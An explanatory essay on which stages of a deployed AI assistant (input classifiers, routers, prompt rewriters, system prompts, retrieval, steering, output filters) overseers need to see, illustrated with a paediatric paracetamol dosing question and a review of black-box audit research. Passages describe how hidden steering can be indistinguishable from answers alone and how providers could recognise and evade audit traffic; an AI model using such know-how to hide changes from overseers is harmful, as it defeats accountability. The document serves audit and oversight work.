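# Which stages of AI input processing must be visible for effective oversight

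## The stages between a prompt and an answer

An AI assistant is software that answers requests in ordinary language. At its centre is a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which text comes next. Other software around the model may sort incoming requests, choose among several models, reword the question, add instructions and documents that the user never typed, or check the reply before anyone reads it. A stage is any step that can change, block, redirect or add to what passes between the user's input and the delivered answer. A system's stages, in the order they act, form its pipeline. The people who oversee the system can see only some of its stages, and how much they need to see is disputed.

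A hospital pharmacist might ask the hospital's assistant for the maximum dose of paracetamol for a 20 kg child. Hospitals already use such assistants. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, and Axios' *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors* (2026) listed Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai Medical Center among the institutions that had begun rolling it out.

The right answer is short. A 20 kg child can have up to 300 mg of paracetamol by mouth per dose and up to 1,200 mg a day. These amounts follow from the limits in *Paracetamol*, a monograph for staff at Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, which are 15 mg per kilogram of body weight per dose and 60 mg per kilogram a day. The prescribers' table in *Weight-based Dosing of Paracetamol in Children* (2024), from Ireland's health service, the HSE, leads to the same figures. It lists 12.5 ml of a syrup with 120 mg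 in every 5 ml, at most four times in 24 hours. A pharmacist would also want to know about one exception, which is that Perth allows inpatients in severe pain up to 90 mg per kilogram a day, or 1,800 mg for this child, for no more than 48 hours.

Several organisations contribute to the assistant's reply. The provider develops and serves the model. The deployer, here the hospital, builds the model into a product or uses it in its own work. Third parties are often involved too, such as a cloud company that resells models or a firm that stores the hospital's documents.

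| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The pharmacist's question | The same question, or an error | Provider or cloud company |
| Router | The request, often with the conversation so far | The same request, addressed to one model | Provider or cloud company; the deployer may choose the settings |
| Prompt rewriter | The question | A reworded question or a search query | Deployer or provider |
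| System prompt | Nothing from the user | Standing instructions ahead of the question | Provider, deployer or both |
| Memory and retrieval | The question or search query | Notes from earlier sessions, passages from documents | Deployer, often on a third party's document store |
| Model, with steering and sampling | The assembled context | A draft answer | Provider or cloud company |
| Output filter | The draft answer | The answer whole, cut or withheld | Provider, deployer or third party |

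### What each stage does

An input classifier is a program that sorts requests, for instance into harmful and harmless. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the classifiers that the company runs for models on its Azure cloud. They check for four kinds of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grade each at one of four severity levels. A prompt over the set level produces an error code, and the hospital's software determines what the user sees instead. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is routine from a pharmacist but could be a warning sign from someone in despair, and a classifier that receives only the text may not be able to tell the two apart.

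The router chooses which model handles the request. Microsoft offers one in Foundry, its service for building AI products. It is a small trained model that processes the whole request, estimates which model in a pool will do best, and forwards the request there. The hospital can pick one of three modes. Balanced is the default, Cost strongly favours cheap models, and Quality picks the best model regardless of price. Microsoft recommends Quality for critical tasks such as medical summaries and Cost for high-volume work such as simple question answering. The pharmacist's question is both medical and simple, so both recommendations could apply. Whoever set up the hospital's assistant chose the mode, perhaps by leaving the default in place.

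The order of the stages varies. Microsoft's router receives the system prompt and conversation history along with the question, so in that product the hospital's instructions are added before the router runs.

A prompt rewriter rewords the question, often to turn a conversational sentence into a better search query. This stage has little documentation. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on following data through language models, places the pre-processing of prompts among the "grey zones" at the model's boundary, because a given system may or may not have it. An overseer therefore needs to know that a system has this stage before asking for its record.

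The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider or deployer puts before the user's words. *Understanding What Shapes an AI Model's Responses*, from the French telecoms company Orange, describes it as a largely hidden layer that sets the assistant's role, tone, priorities and limits. Most providers do not publish their system prompts. Small edits to a system prompt can change how the assistant behaves. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, gives the example of a support assistant told to admit ignorance when the supplied documents do not contain the answer. If that line is changed to "give your best guess", the assistant answers more questions but may also invent more answers. That change would be reckless in a hospital, and users could not see it from the chat window.

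Memory supplies notes from earlier sessions. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and supplies passages. In the usual method, as freeCodeCamp describes it, software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the chunks with the most similar numbers and pastes them into the prompt. OpenAI lets hospitals connect document stores such as Microsoft SharePoint, so answers can draw on their own approved policies. Answers can also draw on the patient's record if the hospital's administrator has switched on OpenAI's link to it.

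The model then receives the assembled context, which is the complete text and other input after all additions and changes. It can be far longer than the question. In a sample response that Microsoft publishes for its router, the input is 3,254 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the answer is one sentence. The sample includes the token count but not the input text, so a developer reading it can't tell what the input contained.

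The model turns the assembled context into an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. Settings such as temperature determine how often the procedure picks less likely tokens. The deployer has only partial control over these settings. For example, if Microsoft's router sends the request to one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, the system ignores the temperature that the hospital chose.

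Steering acts at this point too. It changes the model's internal activations or its word probabilities at run time and leaves the trained weights as they were. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the second kind as a formula. If P(w) is the model's own probability for the next token w, the system serves

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(λ·s(w)),

where s(w) is a score from some outside rule and λ sets how strongly the rule counts. Suppose the model is about to begin its reply to the pharmacist, with a probability of 80% for an opening that leads to the dose and 20% for one that leads to general advice. A rule that favours caution adds λ·s = 2 to the second opening and nothing to the first. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.48. After rescaling, the chance of getting the dose has dropped from 80% to 35%, and not a word of the assembled context has changed. The numbers are invented,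 but the method is established: some watermarking schemes nudge token probabilities in this way to mark text as machine-made. Camargo's paper is a conceptual one, and he offers no evidence that any large provider secretly steers answers for political or commercial ends.

The output filter checks the draft answer before delivery and can cut or replace it. Microsoft runs answers through the same family of classifiers as prompts. If a filtered answer was due in one piece, the hospital's software normally receives no text, only a code that gives the filter as the reason. If the answer was streaming, the stream stops at the segment that triggered the filter. Filters that a hospital builds or buys for itself can also remove one line and pass the rest. According to Microsoft's documentation, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the only record of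 this is an error message in the response data.

Then the hospital's own interface displays the delivered answer, with or without the codes and labels that came along with it.

### The model and the deployed system

Camargo condenses this into the formula "Model ≠ Deployed System". He writes a deployed system's behaviour as a function of eight things. Three come from training: the base model's weights, the effects of fine-tuning on examples, and the effects of tuning on human preferences. The other five are the hidden instructions, the retrieved documents, steering of the activations, steering of the word probabilities, and the sampling settings. These five can change from one day to the next while the model stays the same. His list omits classifiers, routers and rewriters, which also affect the system's behaviour.

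A published test of the model covers the trained part, under the instructions and settings the testers used, while the hospital's pharmacist gets the output of the whole system. If someone complains that "the model" got a dose wrong in March, the error may have come from a search index or a line of instructions that the hospital replaced in April. Camargo argues that an audit has to record the configuration and the date along with the model's name.

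When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its documentation described a system in which a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users nevertheless assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

### Five faults

Each of the following could spoil the pharmacist's answer, and in each of them the rest of the pipeline works as designed.

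The rewriter drops the child's weight. The search still finds the right monograph and the model receives the right rule, 15 mg per kilogram, but it has no weight to multiply by. The only doses left are the maximums that Perth sets for patients of any size, 1,000 mg a dose and 4,000 mg a day. An answer based on these is more than three times too high for a 20 kg child. It is in effect an adult's dose, since a dosing guide for intravenous paracetamol on the website of HPRA, the Irish medicines regulator, lists 15 mg per kilogram for patients between 10 and 33 kg and a flat 1,000 mg for those above 50 kg.

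Retrieval can return an outdated formulary, and limits for children do change. *An evaluation of paracetamol prescribing across the child health wards* (Cheung and Haley, 2016) reviewed the drug charts of 74 children at a British hospital after advice that more than 75 mg per kilogram a day can, rarely, be toxic. It found that 11% had prescriptions that could exceed this figure because the prescriber had written "every 4–6 hours" without a maximum number of doses, which permits six doses, or 90 mg per kilogram a day. The audit shows a gap between guidance and practice after a change, but not that old documents caused it. A UK government notice, *Codeine for analgesia* (July 2013), restricted codeine to children older than 12. A child of 20 kg is normally far younger, so a formulary from before that date could offer a drug the child should not have at all. Perth's monograph carries review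 dates and a warning that printed or personally saved copies are "uncontrolled". A chunk of text in a search index is a similar kind of copy. If the old page retrieved for the pharmacist gave a daily limit of 90 mg per kilogram, the answer for a 20 kg child would be 1,800 mg a day.

The router picks a weaker model. This model multiplies correctly and replies that the child may have 300 mg every four hours, but leaves out the daily maximum. Six doses in 24 hours again total 1,800 mg.

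Steering weakens the answer. The result is a polite, general reply that doses for children depend on weight and that the pharmacist should consult the product information, with no figure given.

The model wrote the dose, "300 mg, up to 1,200 mg a day", but the output filter deleted that line, perhaps because it classified it as advice on self-harm. Only the general part of the answer remains, again without a figure.

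So five faults produce only three kinds of answer. An experienced pharmacist will catch 4,000 mg a day at once and will notice a missing number. 1,800 mg is harder to catch because it is the correct limit for a short course in severe pain, and the pharmacist may mistake it for that limit.

### Four tasks of oversight

An overseer is anyone whose job is to detect, explain, correct or contest what a system does. The pharmacist, the hospital, an outside auditor and a regulator are all overseers.

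Detection means finding that the system's behaviour has changed or gone wrong, and attribution means finding which stage is responsible. Camargo insists on keeping the two apart, and the faults above show why. If the assistant begins to omit doses, a pharmacist can establish that from the answers. But the answers look alike whether steering or the output filter is to blame, so the hospital's technicians would have to look somewhere else to find the cause.

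Correction means repairing the stage and, where necessary, dealing with the answers it has already made wrong. This requires control over the stage as well as knowledge of the fault. The hospital can quickly replace the old formulary and switch the router from Cost to Quality, but its only options for the provider's steering are to complain or buy from someone else. Because different parties control different stages, attributing a fault to the wrong stage sends the complaint to a party that has nothing to fix.

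Contesting what a stage did means challenging it with someone who can reverse it. A pharmacist who keeps getting an error message in response to a question may want to argue that the classifier should allow such questions from hospital staff. To make that argument, it is probably enough to know that the question was blocked and under which rule. Knowing how the classifier works internally would add little, though an engineer fixing the fault might need that information.

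### Four levels of visibility

A stage can be "visible" in four senses. An overseer may know that the stage exists, what rule it follows, that it acted in a particular case, or exactly what it changed. The last of these is the most demanding. Knowing one does not mean knowing the others. The hospital may know that a rewriter exists but not what it did to the pharmacist's question. Or it may have both versions of the question, one with "20 kg" and one without, and still not know the rule that led to the cut.

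Microsoft's router is a real example of a stage that is only partly visible. Its existence and its three modes are public, but a trained model chooses where each question goes, and no one can tell in advance what it will choose. InfoQ (2026) also noted that the announcement of an August 2026 release contained no accuracy figures. Every response names the chosen model, so the hospital can check afterwards which model answered the pharmacist, though it cannot see what a stronger model would have answered.

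Who sees the information and when they see it are separate questions from the level. An overseer can learn something before use, from documentation, a contract or a test; during use, from a notice on the screen; or afterwards, from a log. The hospital's software receives the name of the chosen model with each response, but the pharmacist sees it only if the interface shows it, and a designer who wants a clean screen will leave it out. OpenAI's healthcare product has audit logs and role-based access controls, so there may be a record that the person who asked the question cannot open.

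In the example of the deleted dose, the output filter is visible to the technicians on three levels out of four. They know that it exists, they know at least part of its rule because they chose its settings, and if it leaves a code in the log, they can find out the next morning that it acted. They may not be able to find out what it removed. If the filter works like Microsoft's, the code comes without the withheld text, and Microsoft does not store prompts or answers for the purpose of filtering, so the sentence with the correct dose may no longer exist anywhere. The pharmacist may have read in the staff guide, before using the assistant, that it filters its answers, but has no way to tell that the filter acted on this one. A hospital that promised "full transparency about filtering" could mean only that it tells staff the filter exists, when the pharmacist needed to know that it had acted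 on this answer.

A demand that AI systems be transparent is therefore too vague to agree or disagree with. It needs to specify which stages must be visible, at which level, to which overseer, and for which task. The question has already come up in practice. Anthropic first gave its model Claude Fable 5 safeguards that limited some answers in a way "not visible to the user" and then, as Fortune (2026) reported, decided to make them visible. Seven stages, four levels, four kinds of overseer (user, deployer, auditor, regulator) and four tasks make 448 combinations, without counting differences in timing. In each combination, the stage must be visible to the overseer at that level if the overseer cannot do the task without that knowledge. The pharmacist who wants to detect a missing dose needs to see only the answer, while the technician who has to find out where the dose went needs to see much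 more.

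## What can be learned from the answers alone

Effective oversight may not require seeing any of the processing stages. Anyone can question an assistant and check its replies, and a fault that matters should show up there wherever it began. Google took roughly this position in 2021 when it lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. It gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper, Kolt and colleagues quote the claim in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) and call it unsubstantiated.

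Testing a system from outside can show that it has changed, often for less than a dollar. Such testing rarely shows which stage changed, and Camargo has a short proof that answers alone cannot, in general, identify that stage.

### Two systems, one set of answers

Suppose the model can open its reply to the pharmacist with the dose, with general advice, or with a suggestion to ask a doctor. Let P be the model's own probabilities for these openings and Q any other set of probabilities for them. Camargo shows that a steering rule can turn P into Q as long as every opening possible under Q is also possible under P. This condition is easy to meet because the standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.

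When a steering rule adds an amount to an option's score, it multiplies that option's probability by e to the power of that amount, before any rescaling. Adding the natural logarithm of Q/P therefore multiplies the probability by Q/P, which changes it from P to Q. The new probabilities already sum to one, so they need no rescaling.

| Opening | P | Q | Q/P | Change to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
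| The dose | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | +0.336 |
| General advice | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.405 |
| "Ask a doctor" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |

A second provider might train its model differently, so that it gives the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 without steering. Both systems would then open with the dose seven times in ten. An auditor could collect a million replies from each and still have no evidence about which one steers. The probabilities can match at every later token too, so longer answers don't help.

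The proof covers only rules that change the model's scores. Camargo argues that hidden instructions, retrieval and sampling settings can produce overlapping behaviour in the same way. This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it. The result is purely theoretical, and the rule in the proof is odd because it has Q built into it. To disguise one large model as another on every question, a provider would have to know how the other would answer, and the obvious way to find out is to run it. Real steering rules are cruder and may leave traces. Camargo accepts that timing, token probabilities, open weights or controlled experiments can narrow down the explanations, but these are all information beyond the answers. An auditor who has only the answers has to assume something about the system before naming a cause.

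### How many questions a test needs

Detection is a more modest aim, and often a cheap one. Imagine that the assistant used to open with the dose half the time and now does so 70% of the time. An auditor who knows the old figure exactly wants a test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases and notices a real change of this size in 80% (its "power"). The usual approximation for the number of answers is

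n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 47.

If the auditor also has to estimate the old figure from a sample, the test needs about 93 answers from each version. Small changes take far more answers to detect. By the same formula, telling 50% from 52% takes about 4,900, even when the old figure is known.

These figures assume that the change affects every request. If a narrow safeguard instead acts on only 0.03% of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is 0.9997ⁿ. An auditor would need to send about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once, and would still have to recognise a weakened answer among thousands of normal ones.

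### Does the service run the model it names?

Most research on outside testing deals with the narrow suspicion that customers aren't getting the model they were promised. Customers often reach a model through a company other than its developer, and that company saves money if it secretly serves a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores the weights as less precise numbers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether a service gives a reference model's answers by comparing samples from the service and a reference copy of the model. They gave both the same 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages, collected an average of ten continuations per passage from each, and counted the positions at which pairs of continuations matched. If pairs from the same source match more often than pairs from different sources, by more than chance would explain, the service is not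 giving the reference model's answers. In trials with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

In the summer of 2024 they applied a stricter version, with a 1% false-alarm rate, to 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). Nine providers ran the endpoints, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, does. The sample answers mainly suggest that Perplexity's version produces less varied text than the original. A different sampling setting could cause that, so the difference doesn't prove that Perplexity swapped the model. As the paper discloses, Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test.

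Later tests need less text or catch smaller changes. *Model Equality Testing* compares two sets of answers, while *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per ordinary prompt and checks where it ranks among answers from the auditor's own copy of the claimed model. If the service runs that model, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one answer per prompt, but scores it by the probability the claimed model assigns to it.

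In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to each endpoint every hour and recorded the probabilities returned for the first token of the reply. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return such probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore developed a method that doesn't need them. They searched for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

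When asked for a random number, colour or animal, each model gives some answers more often than others. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses this pattern as a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar multiple-choice questions to check relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models.

The studies report accuracy in different ways. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the error rate when a test is set to reject honest endpoints as often as it accepts false ones.

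| Study | Scale | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | 31 endpoints, 11 failed | Median power 77.4% at 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 189 endpoints over four months, 37 suspected changes on 29 of them | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 53 endpoints over 23 days, 8 changed | AUC 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly tests |
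| Bruckner (2026) | 165 models | Equal error rate 7.3%, or 10.6% with about 120 questions | $0.21 per model |
| Miao and colleagues (2026) | 16 models, 240 simulated swaps | High detection rates at a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, with 250 questions | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

The rows are not directly comparable because the two AUC figures come from benchmarks of deliberately small changes, some as small as a single step of further training. These are much harder to notice than a swapped model. On the 2025 version, the test from *Model Equality Testing* reached an AUC of only 0.670.

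Even with an error rate of 7.3%, most of the endpoints a test flags can be honest. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 serve the wrong model. At that rate, the test flags about 46 of those 50, but also about 69 of the 950 that serve the right model. A flag from such a test is a good reason to investigate further before deciding whether to cancel a contract.

### From a failed test to a cause

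In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used AI services' answers to date 37 suspected changes, but learned little else about them. After detecting some of the changes, the researchers asked four providers whether anything had changed and what. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and without confirmation the researchers couldn't be sure that all 37 changes were real.

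One of the eight changes in the 2026 study has a firm explanation. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29. The test detected the change, but the cause is known from the changelog.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and audited three in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test. The paper treats the drop in accuracy as evidence that the services differ but draws no conclusion about why. It calls a claim deceptive only when the fingerprint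 matches a specific other model, and even then it does not infer intent.

Innocent causes are common enough to justify this caution. *API-TAIL* cites controlled experiments in which different serving software changed a model's answers although the weights and settings stayed the same. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and in 10 of them the answers differed by more than his range for different models. Miao and colleagues found that an overridden setting or system prompt can make an honest relay fail their test. They write that the test alone cannot distinguish a swapped model from added retrieval, tools or other changes in the serving software.

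Outsiders can sometimes learn more by making assumptions. Miao's team also collects fingerprints of likely substitutes and checks which one best explains the relay's answers. In simulations this identifies the substitute accurately, but it assumes that the relay did swap the model and that the substitute is on the list. *AgentProv* (2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. The method assumes that a hidden system prompt changes the wording of an answer more readily than the choice of tool. If so, a service that fails a test of wording but passes a test of tool choice is more likely to have new instructions than a new model. Such a result would suggest which stage changed but wouldn't prove it.

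All these tests need a reference to compare answers with. For an open model such as Llama, the auditor can run the published weights. For a closed model, the reference is usually the developer's own service, so the auditor can check a reseller but not the developer. The hospital's assistant has its own instructions and documents, so there is no second copy to compare it with. The hospital can compare the assistant's current answers with its past ones, which will reveal a change but not a stage that has weakened answers since the first day.

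### What more access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish auditors by what they can inspect. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and train the model further. With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run the same analyses through the provider's systems but can't copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor source code, documentation, training data, deployment details, and the results of the developer's own tests.

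"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" objects to relying on black-box access partly because there are far too many possible inputs to try. For a pipeline, its more important objection is that engineers find faults by testing components one at a time, and a black-box auditor can't separate an input or output filter from the rest of the system.

White-box access doesn't automatically solve this. Casper and colleagues define it as full access to the system, but everything they list under it belongs to the model. In the case of the output filter that deleted the pharmacist's dose, an auditor with the weights could run the model on the same assembled context, see it write "300 mg, up to 1,200 mg a day", and rule out the model as the cause. To find the filter, the auditor would need the deployment details, which Casper and colleagues count as outside-the-box. A hospital investigating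 a missing dose might well learn more from a list of active filters than from the model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum that any informative audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system itself. Auditors can repeat the tests easily and need no theory of how the system works inside. They can also run them without the provider's help. Chauvin's team got no details from four companies and still had a dated list of suspected changes. Tests are also harder to fake than documents. A provider can give every auditor the same reassuring description of its filters, but to fake a test it has to recognise the auditor among its customers and treat those requests differently.

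A provider may still be able to recognise the auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could detect test questions, or mix answers from the right and wrong models to obscure the evidence. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) says its test for models hosted by outside vendors guarantees nothing if the vendor can identify the audit traffic. Bruckner's defence is to ask everyday questions and reword them each time, so that a provider can't look for a fixed list. That probably works against a provider that makes little effort to detect audits. But 120 requests in a row for random numbers and favourite colours would look unusual, even though each question is ordinary.

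Outside testers also depend on providers more than the argument suggests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there but not on OpenAI's own service. Nothing indicates that OpenAI was targeting auditors, but an ordinary product decision can still make a test more expensive or impossible.

Evidence about a system's configuration and evidence from its answers can't replace each other. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the software or configuration that ran, could confirm that a declared filter was active, but it would not show whether the filter deletes correct doses. If the hospital knows that a self-harm filter checks answers about maximum doses, it can test the filter with a few questions about doses instead of sending 10,000 random requests in the hope of triggering it.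 If the filter deletes half of those answers, five questions have a 97% chance of producing at least one deletion.

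## Whether every stage has to be recorded

Since the answers alone rarely identify the stage that changed, a hospital that wants to know why an answer went wrong has to keep records. The most demanding proposal is to record everything, and the case for it is short:

- Any stage can change the answer.
- Nobody can attribute a change to a stage that nobody sees.
- Oversight requires attribution.
- Overseers must therefore see every stage.

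In the strongest form of the argument, to "see" each stage means to have access to its inner workings, but the premises support only a weaker requirement.

### Testing the premises

Any stage can change the answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before replying. On March 26 it began clearing old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, and a bug made the clearing repeat on every later turn. On April 16 it added a system prompt line limiting the length of replies. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked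 like a general decline.

This premise would require recording whatever can affect an answer, and it gives no guidance on where to stop. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chips. Few people would list the compiler among the stages of an assistant, yet it changed answers. The faulty operation gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes, a batch being a group of requests that the hardware processes together. A full account of one pharmacist's answer could therefore need to include how many other people were using the service at that moment.

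Technicians can attribute a change to a stage without seeing how it works inside. If they have the text that entered the output filter and the text that left it, they know whether the filter changed the answer, even if the filter is a sealed program from another company. They can also experiment without knowing how the model processes its input internally. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, reran a broad set of tests, and found that a new line had caused a 3% drop in performance on one test.

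Oversight does not always require attribution, either. A pharmacist can detect and reject a dose of 4,000 mg a day without knowing where it came from. Engineers can sometimes correct a fault without confirming its cause. In 2025, Anthropic rolled back a suspect change for its Sonnet 4 model although its engineers had never reproduced the bug on that model. They needed to know what had changed and when, but they did not need to see every stage.

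Full access doesn't guarantee that a fault can be traced to its cause either. Anthropic builds Claude Code and also runs the model behind it, but still took over a week to find and confirm the cause of the repeated clearing. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test.

It is still reasonable to demand that someone be able to trace a bad answer to the stage that caused it. The number of records this takes depends on how the stages affect one another.

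### What the model's answer depends on

The pipeline can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each piece of text or setting and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. Arrows run from the pharmacist's question to the reworded question, and from the reworded question to the retrieved passages. The reworded question, the passages, the memory notes and the system prompt each have an arrow to the assembled context. The raw answer, which is the model's answer before any filtering, has one arrow from the context and another from the model and its settings, which include steering and sampling. The router affects the raw answer through its choice of model. The last arrow runs from the raw answer through the output filter to the delivered answer.

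In this graph, every path from an earlier text stage to the raw answer passes through the assembled context. The earlier stages and the raw answer are therefore conditionally independent given the context, which means that for someone who already knows the context, learning an earlier stage adds nothing to a prediction of the answer. Similarly, for a single gene, a grandmother affects her grandchild only through the parent between them, so a laboratory that has already tested the parent learns nothing more about the child's chances by testing the grandmother.

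For the assistant, the same relation is

P(raw answer | context, model, earlier text stages) = P(raw answer | context, model),

where the bar means "given" and "model" covers the weights, the steering and the sampling settings in force.

Suppose that on Monday a pharmacist asks about a 20 kg child and the rewriter drops the weight. On Tuesday a colleague forgets to type the weight, and the rewriter passes the question on unchanged. If the two assembled contexts are identical, every possible reply has the same probability on both days. A record of the rewriter would show whether the user or the rewriter left out the weight, but it would add nothing about what the model received.

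The main objection to recording every stage is that a copy of the assembled context shows what text the model acted on, however many stages produced it.

The objection holds only if everything that affects the answer passes through the context. The router reads the question and picks the model, and that choice affects the answer from outside the context, so the record must also identify the model. Steering could do the same, at least in theory, because Camargo's general formula allows the steering score to depend on information about the user. For example, a rule that made answers vaguer for parents than for hospital staff would let the user's identity affect the answer even if the context didn't mention it.

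The context also determines only the probability of each reply. During the 2025 compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Rerunning a saved context may therefore produce a different answer from the one the pharmacist complained about, which is a good reason to save the raw answer too.

### When a set of records is enough

Control engineers have a formal test, called diagnosability, for whether a set of observations is enough to catch a fault. Sampath and colleagues defined it in 1995 for discrete-event systems, which model a factory or a power network as moving from state to state through separate events, such as a valve opening. Sensors detect only some of these events. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded delay after it happens, the observations could not have come from a fault-free run of the system.

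Let s be any run that ends with the fault, t any continuation of s, and O(st) the part of the full run st that the sensors record. The fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, whenever t has at least n events, every run w with O(w) = O(st) also contains the fault.

If the hospital records only delivered answers, the fault in which the output filter deletes the pharmacist's dose is not diagnosable. In a faulty run, the model writes the dose, the filter deletes it, and the pharmacist receives general advice. In a fault-free run, the model could write the same general advice itself and the filter would pass it. The hospital's records would be identical, and waiting doesn't help because each later answer could also have come about either way. If the hospital also records the raw answer, the fault becomes diagnosable as soon as the answer arrives, because only a faulty run has a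 dose before the filter and none after it.

The test is strict because it is based on what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. If an assistant that used to give the dose half the time gave general advice two hundred times in a row, any statistician would conclude that something had changed, although a fault-free run could in theory produce the same sequence. But the test is too lenient for a hospital because it measures delay by the number of events, and a fault that shows up three answers later may already have put a wrong dose on a child's chart.

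Sensors cost money, so engineers look for the smallest set that keeps every fault diagnosable. *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proved that this search belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case. Checking a proposed set is fast, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional sensor.

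That does not justify recording everything in an assistant. Five candidate records give 2⁵ = 32 possible sets, few enough to check by hand. Choosing one of four levels of visibility for each of seven stages gives 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, which a computer can work through if each check is quick. An engineer can also avoid checking every combination, because adding a record never makes a diagnosable fault undiagnosable. The engineer can start with every record, remove one, leave it out if all the faults remain diagnosable, and repeat with the others. None of the records left at the end can be removed without making some fault undiagnosable, although a different set may be smaller.

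### Five faults against five records

Suppose the hospital keeps five records of each request: the text as received, the assembled context with the origin of each part, identifiers for the model and its configuration, the raw answer, and the delivered answer. The table shows what technicians would find after each of the five faults that could spoil the answer about the 20 kg child. "As approved" means the configuration the hospital tested and accepted.

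| Fault | Text as received | Assembled context | Identifiers | Raw answer | Delivered answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter drops the weight | Includes "20 kg" | Reworded question has no weight | As approved | 1,000 mg a dose, up to 4,000 mg a day | Same as raw answer |
| Retrieval returns an outdated formulary | Includes "20 kg" | Old page with a limit of 90 mg per kg a day | As approved | Up to 1,800 mg a day | Same as raw answer |
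| Router picks a weaker model | Includes "20 kg" | Correct question, current monograph | A smaller model | 300 mg every four hours, no daily limit | Same as raw answer |
| Steering weakens the answer | Includes "20 kg" | Correct question, current monograph | Steering setting differs from the approved one | General advice, no figure | Same as raw answer |
| Output filter deletes the dose | Includes "20 kg" | Correct question, current monograph | As approved | 300 mg, up to 1,200 mg a day | General advice, no figure |

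In all five cases, the technicians locate the fault without examining the inside of any component. They read each row from left to right and look for the first record that is wrong. If the weight is in the text as received but missing from the part of the context labelled as the rewriter's, the rewriter lost it. If the context contains a page from an old formulary, labelled with its source and date, retrieval supplied it. The identifiers show the weaker model and the changed steering. A difference between the raw and delivered answers points to the output filter.

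Labels on the context show where each piece of text came from. Without them, a limit of 90 mg per kilogram could have come from retrieval, from memory or from the system prompt. A labelled context does include the output of every stage that adds text, so a defender of the every-stage argument may object that it is simply a record of every text stage under another name. But providers can still withhold a stage's rules, its code and whatever it discarded, which are the parts they are most reluctant to share.

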